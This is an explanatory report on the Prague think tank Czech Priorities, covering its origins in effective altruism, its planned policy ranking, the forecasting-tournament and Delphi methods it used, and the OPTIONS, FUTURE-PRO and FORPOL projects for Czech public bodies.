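# Czech Priorities and its work on policy forecasting and global catastrophic risk

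## How Czech Priorities began and the methods it uses

Czech Priorities (České priority) is a think tank in Prague that tries to bring better evidence and better estimates of the future into Czech public policy. Much of its work since 2020 has concerned forecasting. It has run tournaments in which volunteers assign probabilities to questions that matter to public institutions, and has studied long-term global trends for the Czech government. More recently, it has begun working on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm from events such as pandemics or nuclear war. It originally planned to rank public programmes by how much good each one does per crown spent.

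Jan Kleňha, who trained in political studies at Charles University in Prague, founded Czech Priorities. According to the Sylff Association's *Jan Kleňha*, a short biography on the site of a fellowship programme that supported him, he co-founded and led the Czech Association for Effective Altruism as a master's student, and has developed and led Czech Priorities since 2018. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort and money do the most good.) In a summary of its first forecasting project, Czech Priorities (2022) gave the same year and described itself as an NGO "spun off from the local Effective Altruist group". Both accounts come from inside the organisation. *Smlouva o poskytnutí podpory na základě rámcové dohody*, a grant contract with the Technology Agency of the Czech Republic (TA ČR), a state funder of applied research, gives no founding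 date. It lists Czech Priorities as a registered institute, a Czech legal form for non-profit bodies, with the company number 07816847, an address on Národní street and Kleňha as its representative. The contract was for a modest project, worth up to 882,238.50 crowns, to look for bias in how outside reviewers score the agency's grant applications.

### The plan for a national ranking

*Policy prioritization in a developed country* (Kleňha, 2018) set out the original idea in March 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and asked readers to criticise it. The Copenhagen Consensus Center, where Kleňha then worked, was to run the project. The Center, led by Bjørn Lomborg, grew out of a meeting in Copenhagen in May 2004. By its own account, a Danish government institute under Lomborg brought together nine economists, four of them Nobel laureates, to rank possible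 solutions to world problems. The Center's reasoning, given in *Our story*, is that budgets and attention are limited, so someone has to work out which uses of them help people most. It had since carried out full national projects in Haiti, Bangladesh and India, and wanted to try a developed country.

A Czech philanthropist who lived on Lomborg's street in Prague had promised a fifth of the money. Kleňha hoped to raise the remaining two million dollars during 2018, hire a team and spend two years on the work. The team would collect more than a thousand policy ideas from interested parties, choose 60 to 80 of them, and commission leading economists to estimate the costs and benefits of each. It would then publicise the results with a "price tag" on each item, so that newspapers could report, for example, how many crowns of benefit an extra crown spent on pre-school education would bring. Kleňha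 expected the publicity to put pressure on politicians until some found it both sensible and popular to adopt a few of the top items.

To produce such a ranking, an economist estimates each programme's costs and benefits to society in money, converts future sums into present values and divides the benefits by the costs. In an invented example, railway repairs cost 100 million crowns and almost immediately save travellers time worth 400 million, or four crowns for each crown spent. New nursery places cost 20 million and lead to 160 million in higher earnings, or eight crowns for each crown spent, so they rank above the railway repairs.

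But if the higher earnings arrive only after twenty years, they count for less, because economists value a future crown below a present one and use a discount rate to set the difference. At 3 per cent a year, the nurseries' 160 million is worth about 89 million today, or 4.4 crowns per crown spent, which is still slightly better than the railway. At 5 per cent it is worth about 60 million, or 3 crowns per crown, and the railway has the better ratio. Kleňha named these as the two rates the Center had used in earlier projects. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the total gain. The railway leaves society 300 million crowns better off, while the nurseries add less than 70 million at either rate, so a government that could fund only one of them might reasonably choose the railway even when the nurseries have the better ratio.

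Kleňha thought the Czech Republic was a good place for a trial. With ten million people, it was small enough for a few determined outsiders to influence its institutions, and its economic performance had long tracked Germany's, which would help in judging later whether a policy had changed anything. He reported an informal commitment from the Ministry of Finance and described the prime minister at the time as controversial but pragmatic, and as someone who claimed to like data-based politics. In the worst of his four scenarios, nobody could implement the results because the method had handled long-term effects badly or the project had been discredited, but people would still learn that national rankings in rich countries need more care or do not work.

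*České priority*, an undated project card from the Copenhagen Consensus Center filed with the Technology Agency, names Kleňha as the contact. The project's stated goal was to redirect one per cent of the state budget, over the long term, to the most effective programmes. The list of programmes was to be independent, apolitical and drawn from all sectors. The Center was also seeking partners through the card. It still needed a co-applicant for the grant, ideally an economic institute with national reach, and a state body to back the project, ideally the Ministry of Finance, the Office of the Government or the National Budget Council.

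### Objections to the plan

The most searching reply to Kleňha's post came from a commenter who liked the project. One worry was that the public will not always support the most important priorities, so a project that relies on public pressure may have to choose between the messages most likely to bring change and the ones its authors most believe. The commenter also thought the Center had spoken mainly to international policymakers until then, and doubted that the same methods and expertise would suit a campaign aimed at Czech public opinion.

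Kleňha answered that the project would say what was most true. If a priority was hard to implement, politicians would ignore it, but the public would at least have heard of it. He did expect public sentiment to matter more than it had in poorer countries, and he pointed to contacts with influential local media and planned round tables with parties and members of the parliamentary budget committee. His answer addresses the project's honesty better than its ability to persuade. Good contacts help a campaign somewhat, but they do not show that an organisation used to one audience can persuade another.

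The same commenter asked whether researchers should start from proposals already on the political agenda. Some wider questions seemed to come first: whether preventing very bad government decisions matters more than improving good ones, whether preventing a slide into authoritarianism outweighs any single policy, and how to choose measures that the next government will not undo. The commenter suspected that the best policies would improve how government itself makes decisions, since a government that decides better will get more of its later policies right.

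Kleňha agreed about the aim, but said that a cost-benefit ratio for "improving institutional decision-making" would be almost impossible to calculate. The project could analyse parts of it, such as measures against corruption. It would look for measures with large effects per crown that were unpopular, underfunded or little known, rather than for bad existing policies. Each analyst would have to weigh how durable a measure was against how acceptable it was. This was a serious concession because the ranking could only include measures whose costs and benefits economists could estimate, which excluded the critic's preferred candidate.

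In a third exchange, the commenter thought the Center gave little weight to unlikely outcomes with an enormous impact, such as extreme climate change, which many effective altruists consider a top priority, and asked whether discounting explained the difference. Kleňha replied that measures against such risks would certainly be among the thousand ideas, though perhaps not among the 60 to 80 that economists would analyse. Another reader defended the discount rate, arguing that if incomes grow by about 3 per cent a year, people in the future will be richer and an extra dollar will benefit them less. The reader's view was that discounting at the rate of growth accounts for this without treating their welfare as less important than ours.

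### What became of the ranking

In November 2019 Czech Priorities published a cost-benefit manual for researchers, *Průvodce analýzou nákladů a přínosů* (Zapletalová, Rosenberg and Frűhauf, 2019). Analysts were to compare every measure with what would probably happen without it. They were to use the same assumptions about values such as those of time and health, so that results from different studies would be comparable. They were to report both the benefit-cost ratio and the net gain in crowns, over 10 years and over 40. They also had to test how much each result depended on uncertain inputs by changing every input by one per cent. For inputs that were both influential and uncertain, they had to calculate the value at which benefits would equal costs.

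Zapletalová and colleagues acknowledged the ratio's limits. In theory, no government should adopt a measure with a ratio below one, but they made exceptions for measures such as protecting historic monuments, where much of the benefit has no price, and for expensive help to people who need intensive support. The Center also had a smaller role by this time. Czech Priorities issued the manual under its own name, with a six-member expert council of mostly Czech economists, and Lomborg appears only in a long list of outside experts whom the team thanked for advice.

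The national ranking seems never to have been published. The manual describes the comparisons as future work. The following year, in a call for student theses to be defended in 2021, Czech Priorities offered stipends of 16,000 crowns for work on research gaps, including a method for prioritising public policies and a map of the country's actual priorities. It had therefore probably not finished the ranking by then.

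Czech Priorities wrote that the lack of reliable forecasts about COVID-19 had inspired its forecasting project, which therefore concentrated on crises that call for a quick response from government. This does not explain what happened to its earlier work. Money may have played a part, since the ranking needed two million dollars from donors while the Technology Agency was willing to pay for forecasting, but this is a guess. Kleňha remained interested in national priorities. He came to argue that deciding which problems matter most is so complex that it will remain largely a matter of judgement, and that the best available test of anyone's answer is what experts agree on some years later.

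Czech Priorities has close ties to effective altruism and has become more open about them. In a 2018 post, Kleňha said that the project ran separately from the Czech association's activities and that its staff did not publicly connect the two. He had at first decided to seek only money that would not otherwise go to AI safety, to promoting effective altruism or to projects in poor countries, but by the time of the post he was arguing that the movement's donors might do well to fund the project. Some of them later funded other work, including a tournament that Czech Priorities ran for Czech ministries in 2022 and 2023 with money from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, one of the movement's grant-makers. In a report on the tournament, Czech Priorities called itself an "EA-aligned think tank". Its founder, some of its funding and much of its vocabulary come from the movement, while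 the Czech state has paid for other projects.

### Forecasting and how to score it

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgement to estimate the probability of a future event, in a form that can be scored later. The forecaster may use statistics, but no formula determines the answer. The question has to be exact. "Will inflation be high?" is too vague to score, but "Will the Czech Statistical Office report annual inflation above 5 per cent for December?" will have a definite answer on a known day. A forecaster might answer 70 per cent and add a rationale, the written reasoning behind the number, which officials often find most useful.

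The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. If inflation does pass 5 per cent, the 70 per cent forecast missed by 0.3 and scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If it does not, the miss is 0.7 and the score 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent always scores 0.25. (Some platforms add together the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score, so comparisons hold only within one version.)

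Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely and reports 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 100 per cent raises the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50 per cent raises it to 0.25. A single score reveals very little about skill, which shows only over many questions, because even a sensible forecast of 70 per cent should fail three times in ten.

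A forecasting tournament supplies those questions. Many people give probabilities on the same set, usually revising their forecasts as news comes in, and the organisers rank the contestants by accuracy. The organisers get a forecast on each question and a list of good forecasters they can call on again. Prizes for the top places slightly weaken the incentive to be honest, since a contestant who needs to finish near the top may gain by giving an extreme forecast and hoping to be lucky.

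Organisers then combine the individual forecasts into one, a step called aggregation. The simplest method is to take the average or the median, while more elaborate methods give extra weight to people with good records or to recent forecasts. If three people say 60, 70 and 90 per cent and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, or about 0.087 on average. Their average forecast, 73 per cent, has a squared error of 0.071. Under this scoring rule, the average forecast can never score worse than its members do on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree. It can still score worse than the best individual forecast, as it does here, but nobody knows beforehand whose forecast that will be. Averaging also doesn't help much when everyone makes the same mistake.

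### Foresight and Delphi

Forecasting is one part of foresight, the methods that governments use to think about possible futures. Most of the other methods do not produce probabilities. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. Scenario planning describes several futures so that officials can check whether a policy would still work in each. Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there. These methods suit questions that are too distant or vague for a scored forecast, but that distance or vagueness also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the methods were used well.

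Delphi is a method for reaching a common judgement among a group of experts. The experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, for two or more rounds in total. Anonymity makes it easier for them to change their minds and keeps the most senior person from dominating. The result is a considered opinion that may be wrong, and a Delphi on which global trends will matter most to Czechia in 2040 can't be checked for many years.

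Czech Priorities tried to connect forecasting tournaments with Delphi panels. *Improving national strategic foresight with the use of forecasting tournaments* (2022) describes a design in which tournament participants predict what a Delphi panel will conclude. The idea comes from reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting another group's judgement when the true outcome is too far off to wait for. Organisers can score the tournament as soon as the panel finishes, and the experts on the panel can read the forecasters' arguments before they decide. The score measures how well participants predict the experts' conclusions, so it reflects their ability to predict the future only to the extent that the experts are right.

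## The first tournament and the megatrends study, 2020 to 2021

Czech Priorities began its forecasting work with two applied-research grants from the Technology Agency. One paid for OPTIONS, a tournament on questions that would have answers within months, so the organisers could score the forecasts quickly. The other paid for FUTURE-PRO, a study of megatrends, which are long-term global changes, such as population ageing or automation, that affect many areas of policy. For this study, the organisers had to find a way to score people's judgements without waiting for the outcomes.

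### OPTIONS

The organisers of OPTIONS wanted to find the best forecasters in the Czech Republic and have them advise the government in crises. They followed the approach of the American psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified a small group of unusually accurate amateurs, the "superforecasters". OPTIONS ran in 2021 on a forecasting platform from the software company Cultivate Labs and had four ten-day rounds.

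Registrants first had to pass a 90-minute online session on calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. According to Czech Priorities, 848 people registered, 534 passed the session and 238 completed all four rounds. Of the participants, 60 per cent were under 35, and two thirds had at least a master's degree. They forecast and commented under nicknames taken from the world's cities.

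The tournament had 24 main questions, all due to resolve in under four months. The national cybersecurity agency, the National Institute of Mental Health, the national drug-monitoring centre and other public bodies helped define them. The 30 forecasters with the best overall Brier scores won between $100 and $1,500 each, and an expert board awarded $100 for each of the 20 most useful comments. The organisers designed the incentives to encourage people to forecast early, update often and share what they knew. Participants made more than 10,000 forecasts and spent an average of an hour on each question.

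The tournament produced a 60-person "expert forecasting team", equal in size to a quarter of those who finished. It is hard to tell from 24 questions how much better its members were than the others. A forecaster who answers 70 per cent on 24 unrelated questions, when 70 per cent is the right probability each time, still has about a 15 per cent chance of getting a worse Brier score than someone who answers 50 per cent throughout. A team chosen on such a record will probably be better than average, but some of its members will have been lucky.

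Czech Priorities later suggested using tournaments mainly for recruitment. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration*, the organisation's report on its next project, proposed using short-term, attractive questions to find talent, and a standing group of proven forecasters to answer the questions officials care about, which are often harder, duller and longer-term.

### The manual for public bodies

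Czech Priorities also wrote a manual on using judgmental forecasting in public decisions, for analysts in public administration who have never done forecasting. It gives step-by-step advice on organising a tournament, with examples from OPTIONS.

An office that copied the OPTIONS procedure might find recruitment the hardest part. At the same drop-out rate, it would need to register about 360 people to have 100 left at the end.

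### What went with accuracy

The organisers rewarded updating and commenting. In *Factors influencing the accuracy of judgements in the Czech forecasting tournament*, a master's thesis he defended at the Prague University of Economics and Business in 2023, Adam Kouba examined whether these and other factors were related to accuracy. Five of his six factors measured activity: the number of comments a forecaster wrote, the length of those comments, the votes they received, the number of times the forecaster updated, and the time spent on the forecast. The sixth was active open-mindedness, a person's readiness to look for evidence against their own view and to change their mind.

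Kouba had 4,942 forecasts from 212 participants, 97 per cent of the number there would have been if every participant had answered all 24 questions once. He looked for correlations in all the data, then within clusters of similar records that the k-means algorithm had formed, and then on a single question. Only two of the six factors were associated with accuracy, and he called both associations very weak.

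This gives little support to the idea that busier forecasters are more accurate, but it doesn't rule it out, because the luck in single forecasts would hide a modest effect of effort. Comments are also public, so if everyone updates on a useful fact, the person who posted it gains no advantage over the rest. The correlation would then be near zero even though the comment made the whole group more accurate. Paying for comments may therefore still make sense, though the amount people write is probably a poor basis for choosing advisers.

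### FUTURE-PRO

FUTURE-PRO ran from October 2020 to June 2021 for the Office of the Government. The team had to devise and apply a method, VÝME, for deciding which megatrends and "grand societal challenges" matter most to Czechia and need large-scale research. *Aktuální analýza výzev v oblasti šíření inovací a digitalizace* (Kučera, Kučera and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Ministry of Industry and Trade, quotes the project's definition of a challenge as a cluster of problems that will require collective action to solve. For example, population ageing is a megatrend, while a labour force unprepared for new kinds of work is a challenge.

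The work started from a long list of candidates. Kleňha planned to include 20 to 40 and to recruit 150 to 250 people with basic forecasting training. These participants would compete for money by predicting which five to ten candidates a panel of experts would rank highest. The experts would then judge the candidates in a Delphi, with access to the participants' arguments.

With the experts' help, the team settled on 20 megatrends and 23 challenges. The megatrends included climate change, new migration flows, the shift in the centre of the world economy and the spread of automation. The challenges included pressure on democracy, water shortages and the risk of infrastructure failure. The team wrote a card for each item, covering its development so far, outlook, likely effects, global and European goals, possible solutions and the situation in Czechia.

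A list this broad is unlikely to leave out anything important, but its breadth also means it doesn't much help a government decide what to fund first. The ranking is the useful part, though nobody can check it against events for a long time.

### A tournament that predicted a Delphi

Czech Priorities based its answer to this on reciprocal scoring, which in its full form uses two separate groups. Organisers score each forecaster on how close their answer is to the other group's median. A forecaster who thinks the other group is careful and has much the same evidence does best by working out and reporting the most accurate answer, because the other group will probably arrive near it too. But a forecaster who expects the other group to make a particular mistake has an incentive to predict that mistake instead of answering honestly.

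In FUTURE-PRO, tournament participants predicted the experts' ratings, not the other way round. In an invented example, an expert panel rates the importance of three trends out of ten and gives ageing 8, migration 6 and consumerism 3. Anna predicted 7, 6 and 4, so her squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. Petr predicted 5, 8 and 3, so his are 9, 4 and 0, a total of 13. Anna wins because her total is lower. But Petr may have given migration an 8 because he believed it deserved one, and the score does not reflect this even if he turns out to be right in twenty years.

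Petr could also try to persuade the panel. If a well-argued comment has an even chance of moving the experts' rating of migration from 6 to 8, his best forecast becomes 7, with an expected squared error of 1, versus 2 for a forecast of 6 or 8. If he is sure of persuading them, he should forecast 8. Participants therefore gain by giving the experts good arguments, which was one purpose of the design. But this also makes a successful prediction harder to interpret, because a participant can score well by foreseeing what the experts will think or by influencing it.

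Kleňha described the trial in *Improving national strategic foresight with the use of forecasting tournaments*, whose stated aim was to find out whether the design was feasible. He found that it could be used in practice, and reported that taking part seemed to make people better at predicting a group consensus. Two peer reviewers approved the article. Neither finding shows whether the experts reached better conclusions with the tournament than they would have without it. To test that, the team would have needed a second panel that never saw the participants' arguments, and a standard for judging which panel's conclusions were better.

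### The proposal to forecast national priorities

Before the tournament began, Kleňha published a much more ambitious version of the idea and invited criticism. Under this proposal, a government would give every voter a yearly credit of, say, $200 to divide among 20 to 40 public causes, then spend the money accordingly. Three years later, a panel of experts would state its priorities, and the few per cent of voters whose choices had come closest to them would receive a substantial reward.

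Voters would allocate the credit by quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes for a cause rises with the square of their number, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The $200 buys about 14 votes for one cause, or about 7 for each of four, so people have a reason to spread their support. Kleňha expected about 70 per cent of participants to act as "activists" and fund what they wanted now, and the other 30 per cent to act as "forecasters" and try for the reward. He had no evidence for the split, and one reader thought 95 per cent would be activists.

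Another reader objected that Kleňha's mechanism would reward citizens for guessing what experts will say, and experts can be badly wrong about what matters. Anyone who knows who is on the panel can often predict its answer from the members' known opinions, without thinking about the world. On this view, it is most important to test whether the experts' judgments match reality, but the mechanism tests only how well the public predicts those judgments.

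Kleňha accepted that few experts have a good grasp of national priorities, but he thought a Delphi with people from varied fields was the best method available, in line with his view that later expert agreement is the best test of such judgements. To stop participants from tailoring their answers to known opinions, he would announce only the fields on the panel and keep the names secret. Where a small country has too few specialists to keep their leanings hidden, he suggested including doctoral students and other junior researchers so that the panel could change each time. These measures make the panel harder to guess but do little about errors that most experts in a field share, which was the more serious part of the objection.

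The same critic proposed breaking the large question into smaller ones that events would settle, such as whether some new category of government spending will exceed a given share of GDP, whether the Czech Republic will experience war within a given number of years, or whether any of a list of technologies will make a sudden leap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, was already doing this, and Kleňha called its approach very useful and said he was in touch with it. The critic admitted that the method needs a great many questions and a good scheme for connecting them to priorities. That scheme would depend on judgement, since somebody has to decide how much a given risk of war should count against a given rise in health spending. But the answers to the smaller questions would show whether the beliefs behind a ranking were accurate, which a Delphi can't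 do.

Kleňha also considered whether such forecasts would undermine themselves. If everyone expects a cause to become a priority and funds it, the problem may be solved within three years and drop off the experts' list. He thought this unlikely for causes as large as climate change or air pollution. He welcomed the opposite effect, in which a forecaster's arguments attract money and attention to a neglected cause until the experts agree that it is a priority. That effect is good only if the arguments are sound, and a forecaster would earn the same reward for a persuasive but mistaken campaign.

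The reader who had doubted the experts also thought that the coming trial's 150 to 250 participants would be too few to include many outstanding forecasters, and that participants should be able to suggest their own trends. Asked whether he was trying to do too many things at once, Kleňha conceded that he might be, and that public budgeting and the forecasting of priorities could be separate experiments. He also expected a full Delphi to be slow and expensive. To reduce the time and expense, junior experts could predict what a senior panel would say, and a real panel would follow only one tournament in four, chosen at random. Prizes in those tournaments would be four times as large, so the expected prize would stay the same with a quarter as many panels.

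### The evaluation in the dissertation

Kleňha (2025) returned to the project in his doctoral dissertation at Charles University, *Improving Strategic Foresight in Public Policymaking*. He evaluated it retrospectively and found that methods with broad participation produced results "of a comparable quality" to those of the expert Delphi. He concluded that using the judgement of large groups in strategic foresight is sensible, and that tournaments can improve participation and may improve the results.

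Megatrends take decades to play out, so a finding of comparable quality after four years cannot mean that the chosen ones proved to be the most important. An evaluation this early has to use a nearer standard, such as the opinion of later experts, and so has the same problem that Kleňha's critic had raised. The two sets of results may not be independent either. Where experts had seen the participants' arguments, some agreement between the groups would be expected even if both were wrong. Kleňha was also evaluating a project that his own organisation had run.

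Charles University failed Kleňha's dissertation, *Improving Strategic Foresight in Public Policymaking*, in December 2024 and passed a new version in June 2025, with Jan Oliver Schwarz and Martijn van der Steen as examiners both times. In the 2024 abstract, Kleňha suggested that tournaments could serve as a stand-alone method even for long-term foresight, and so might be a cheaper alternative to experts. The 2025 abstract omits that suggestion and presents tournaments as something to combine with expert methods. The examiners may have objected to the stronger claim, though the change of wording alone doesn't establish that. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since the trial had tested a tournament alongside a Delphi and not as a replacement for one.

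### What research planners took from the study

FUTURE-PRO was meant to guide public research, and official documents confirm that planners used it. In 2023 Technology Centre Prague, which prepares analyses for Czech research policy, drew up a list of long-term challenges for Czech society at the request of the Office of the Government. The list was part of preparing new national priorities for oriented research, which is research directed at particular public needs. The government's research council discussed it on 30 June 2023. According to Kučera and colleagues, who work at the same centre, the list draws on FUTURE-PRO "among other things".

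The centre reduced the 23 challenges to five broad ones: adaptation to climate change, demographic change and ageing, the energy transition, trust in democracy together with security, and technological change. When Kučera and colleagues matched the two lists, every original challenge except the adaptation of the education system fitted under one of the five. Some of the matches are loose. For example, they put unpreparedness for new kinds of work, new ethical dilemmas and poor health under ageing, though none of these is specifically about old people. The five also roughly match the themes of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, so planners might well have arrived at a similar list without the Czech study.

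A presentation by Ondřej Pokorný (2023), also of the centre, shows how such a challenge was supposed to become a research priority. The energy transition, for example, leads to a strategic direction, the decarbonisation and decentralisation of energy, which leads to goals such as low-emission sources and energy storage. Planners would then compare existing research capacity with what was needed and decide where to concentrate. Very little of what was distinctive in FUTURE-PRO remains by this stage, and its ranking of megatrends is not visibly used.

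The 2024 study for the Ministry of Industry and Trade was done to prepare for an update of the national strategy that directs research and innovation support towards areas of Czech strength. Kučera and colleagues list FUTURE-PRO first among four key sources, but they took their own categories mainly from the five challenges of 2023. The megatrends study can therefore fairly be called a basis of research strategy, though not the main one. The documents show which ideas planners used, but not whether this changed how any research money was allocated.

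The people who took up the study knew its makers. A project description for Prague's innovation strategy names the partners as Technologické centrum AV ČR (the earlier name of Technology Centre Prague) and České priority. This working relationship probably helped FUTURE-PRO reach national planners, and it makes their use of the study weaker evidence that the method had persuaded people with no connection to it.

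## Forecasting for ministries, 2022 to 2023

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Czech officials soon had to plan housing, school places and language teaching for an unknown number of refugees. Czech Priorities asked its forecasters how many would come, and turned their answers into two scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals. A year later, in an interim report on its next tournament, Czech Priorities wrote that over 430,000 refugees had arrived by the end of 2022, and that widely circulated estimates at the time, which it did not name, had predicted tens of thousands.

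PAQ Research, a Czech non-profit that studies social problems, used the scenarios in *Integrace ukrajinských uprchlíků v ČR 2022+* (2022), a study of how to integrate the refugees. It wrote the study with six people from Czech Priorities and a few independent authors, and published it on 16 March, three weeks into the war. The study uses the scenarios to estimate what the state would need. It puts the cost of a year of language teaching and other support in primary schools at 1.2 to 2.1 billion crowns, depending on the number of refugees. The higher scenario is 500,000 refugees. Beyond that number, the study assumes that other countries would have to take some of them, and it does not work out the long-term consequences.

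Czech Priorities reports that several ministries used the study to design support for housing, education and employment. This is plausible, since the researchers had consulted staff at the ministries responsible for all three. PAQ Research's *Integrace ukrajinských uprchlíků* (2023), a review one year on, describes two measures that match the study's advice. The state paid more to households that took in refugees, and most refugee children joined Czech classes, although the first plans had been for Ukrainian schools. But PAQ Research was reviewing its own recommendations, and both measures would have made sense with far fewer refugees, so it is hard to say how much the forecast contributed.

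The forecast is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because its range would have looked right on almost any definition of "arrivals". MPSV (2022), the Czech labour ministry, counted 390,000 refugees by July 2022. Rovensky (2023), writing for a Czech policy institute, gives 473,216 grants of temporary protection, the legal status that let Ukrainians stay, in 2022. By 1 April 2023 the total had reached 504,107, but only 325,742 of those people were still in the country. Three of these four counts fall between the study's two scenarios, and the fourth is less than one per cent above the higher one. The study gives neither scenario a probability, so a Brier score cannot be calculated, and it does not rule out more than 1.2 million arrivals.

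The forecast's date also matters, because the forecasters deserve more credit if they answered in the first days of the war. Czech Priorities says only that they answered quickly. Czech authorities issued almost 252,000 visas by the end of March. At an even pace, they would have issued nearly 150,000 by the day the study came out, when anyone following the count could already have ruled out an estimate in the tens of thousands.

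Even one well-dated success would be weak evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled team gets the outcome inside a range like this eight times in ten, and a mediocre team five times in ten. If someone initially thought the team was equally likely to be either, one success should raise their estimate that it is skilled to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 per cent. The figure should be lower if the organisation would not have reported a miss. The forecasters did, however, get the order of magnitude right, which mattered most for planning.

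The forecast had reached ministries as part of an analysis they already wanted, so Czech Priorities concluded that, until officials start asking for forecasts, it makes sense to include them in commissioned analytical work. In its next project, it mostly took the harder approach of contacting public offices one at a time to ask what they wanted to know.

### FORPOL's partners and their questions

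FORPOL, short for Forecasting for Policy, ran from October 2022 to March 2023. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund granted $275,560 for it in July 2022. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, hosted its forecasting tournament on a private Czech-language site. Forecasters answered 54 questions, and the team wrote 16 reports for 16 partner institutions. Kleňha published the results in September 2023 in Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)*. The grant comes to about $17,000 per report, although the project also produced a study of the method and guidelines for other organisers.

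Some institutions were counted more than once among the 16 partners. The interim report of March 2023 lists 15 partners, but the education ministry appears three times, for school deferrals, the demand for teachers and lifelong learning, and the regional development ministry appears twice. Among the other partners, the health ministry's topic was the end of the COVID-19 epidemic, the Technology Agency's was research funding and the justice ministry's was forensic experts. Three partners were outside government: a polling agency, the Pirate Party's policy institute and a charity that teaches women to code. Czech Priorities avoided foreign policy and intelligence because it wanted to see where else forecasting could be useful and because it knew more senior officials in the domestic ministries.

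The first phase, scoping, took several meetings with each partner. The team found it best to ask what an office needed before showing anyone what a forecasting question looks like. Officials often asked who the forecasters were (mostly male graduates aged 30 to 40), but none refused to take part because of the answer. The more common difficulty was that officials asked about the distant future, and the organisers had to intervene constantly to keep almost every question from being long-term. Some topics had no usable data at all. The organisers advise dropping such topics rather than giving forecasters a bad question to please a partner.

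Forecasts were most likely to be useful when they fed into work already under way. If a topic was only of general interest, or the partner wanted support for an argument it was already making, the partner seldom had enough reason to act on the answer. Scoping could also do harm, because an official who spent hours on questions and got nothing usable might come to dislike forecasting.

Policymakers did not want probabilities in one chapter of a document that had none elsewhere, so the team looked for issues that would have their own discussion or paper. The refugee study had avoided this problem by giving the forecast as two round numbers, which were easier for officials to use but could not be scored for accuracy.

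### Keeping the forecasters

In the second phase, the organisers posted two to four questions on each topic and left them open for three weeks. The interim report gives an average of 100 forecasters and the final report gives 72. The two figures probably count different things, such as people per topic and people per question. Falling participation does not easily explain the gap, because if 15 topics had drawn 100 people each and a sixteenth only 40, the average would still have been about 96. The median participant made 18 predictions, enough to cover at most a third of the questions.

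Participation fell from about 160 active forecasters a week to about 40. Czech Priorities blamed the length of the tournament, the complexity of the questions and the number of questions that would not resolve in time to count towards prizes. The most useful questions were often the least attractive to volunteers, because an office might need a forecast of an obscure indicator that took hours of reading before a volunteer felt able to give a number. Many volunteers did not do that reading, so people who already knew the subject wrote most of the rationales. This weakens the case for averaging forecasts, which works best when many people contribute different information.

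Prizes awarded every three weeks for the most informative rationales were the most effective explicit reward for keeping forecasters involved. They raised the general quality of the rationales, though the organisers saw no sign of forecasters trying to outdo each other. The team also recommended shorter tournaments and a few questions that resolve soon after opening, to give forecasters early feedback.

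In March it suggested that the wide range of subjects might have been a burden, because each new topic meant learning a new field. By September it was reporting that forecasters strongly favoured a wide range. Both may be true of different people, since forecasters who disliked changing subject every three weeks had more reason to leave before they were asked.

One reader of the final report, who had run a forecasting event in a British government department, asked whether people forecast better when they believe a decision depends on the answer. The organisers replied that participants certainly cared who would use their forecasts, but that neither turnout nor accuracy, as far as they could measure it, had varied much between questions. They had come to think that forecasters need to know somebody is paying attention to their forecasts, but that making the questions more relevant than that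 adds little. They based this mainly on exit interviews with the top forecasters, who were the least likely to need such encouragement.

Domain experts were harder to recruit than amateurs. The team held two online consultations where forecasters could listen to leading specialists and question them. When it approached experts individually, some would not give probabilities, some argued that nobody could sensibly do so, and some saw no benefit in combining their knowledge with a crowd's opinions. The experts' involvement probably did little to raise the partners' own trust in the forecasts, but it helped later, when a partner passed the report to colleagues who had never heard of forecasting but recognised an expert's name on it.

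### From a report to a decision

In the third phase, implementation, each partner received a report with the combined forecasts and the main reasons behind them. The organisers came to prefer reports of three to ten pages for a handful of questions. A report alone was rarely enough, so the team held follow-up meetings to agree on next steps and sometimes drafted an email that officials could use to forward the results.

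Even so, Czech Priorities estimates that only about a quarter of promising leads complete the process. It does not define a lead. If the 16 partners all finished, the team must have started with about 64 leads. If the 16 were the leads, about four finished, which would fit its statement that "a handful" of partners had acted on the forecasts. Either way, willingness to try forecasting was fairly common, but few leads followed through. Czech Priorities attributes this to the low priority policymakers give forecasting and to the number of steps at which the process can fail.

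Its main Czech example of a forecast that someone acted on concerns personal debt. The labour ministry had chosen insolvency and foreclosures as its topic. "Foreclosure" here means the enforced collection of a debt from someone's wages or property. The government's economic advisers (NERV) estimated in *Redukce počtu lidí v předlužení a související šedé ekonomiky* that about 400,000 people were caught in multiple foreclosures they could not resolve. At least half of those who were economically active kept their official income down as a result, and the state lost 5 to 12 billion crowns a year in revenue. The advisers thought the main remedy had to be debt relief, a court process in which people repay what they can for a fixed period and are then free of the rest.

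A ministry redesigning such a process needs to know how many people will use it. In an invented example, forecasters answer two conditional questions, predicting that 30,000 people will enter debt relief next year if parliament shortens the repayment period to three years and 18,000 if it does not. The ministry can then plan for about 12,000 more cases if the law changes. Only one forecast can be scored, because only one condition will come true. The law may also not account for the whole difference. If parliament is more likely to shorten the period during a recession, some of the extra 12,000 people would have applied anyway. FORPOL included a few conditional questions, and the organisers said afterwards that working out such causal links with the institutions might have deserved a separate project.

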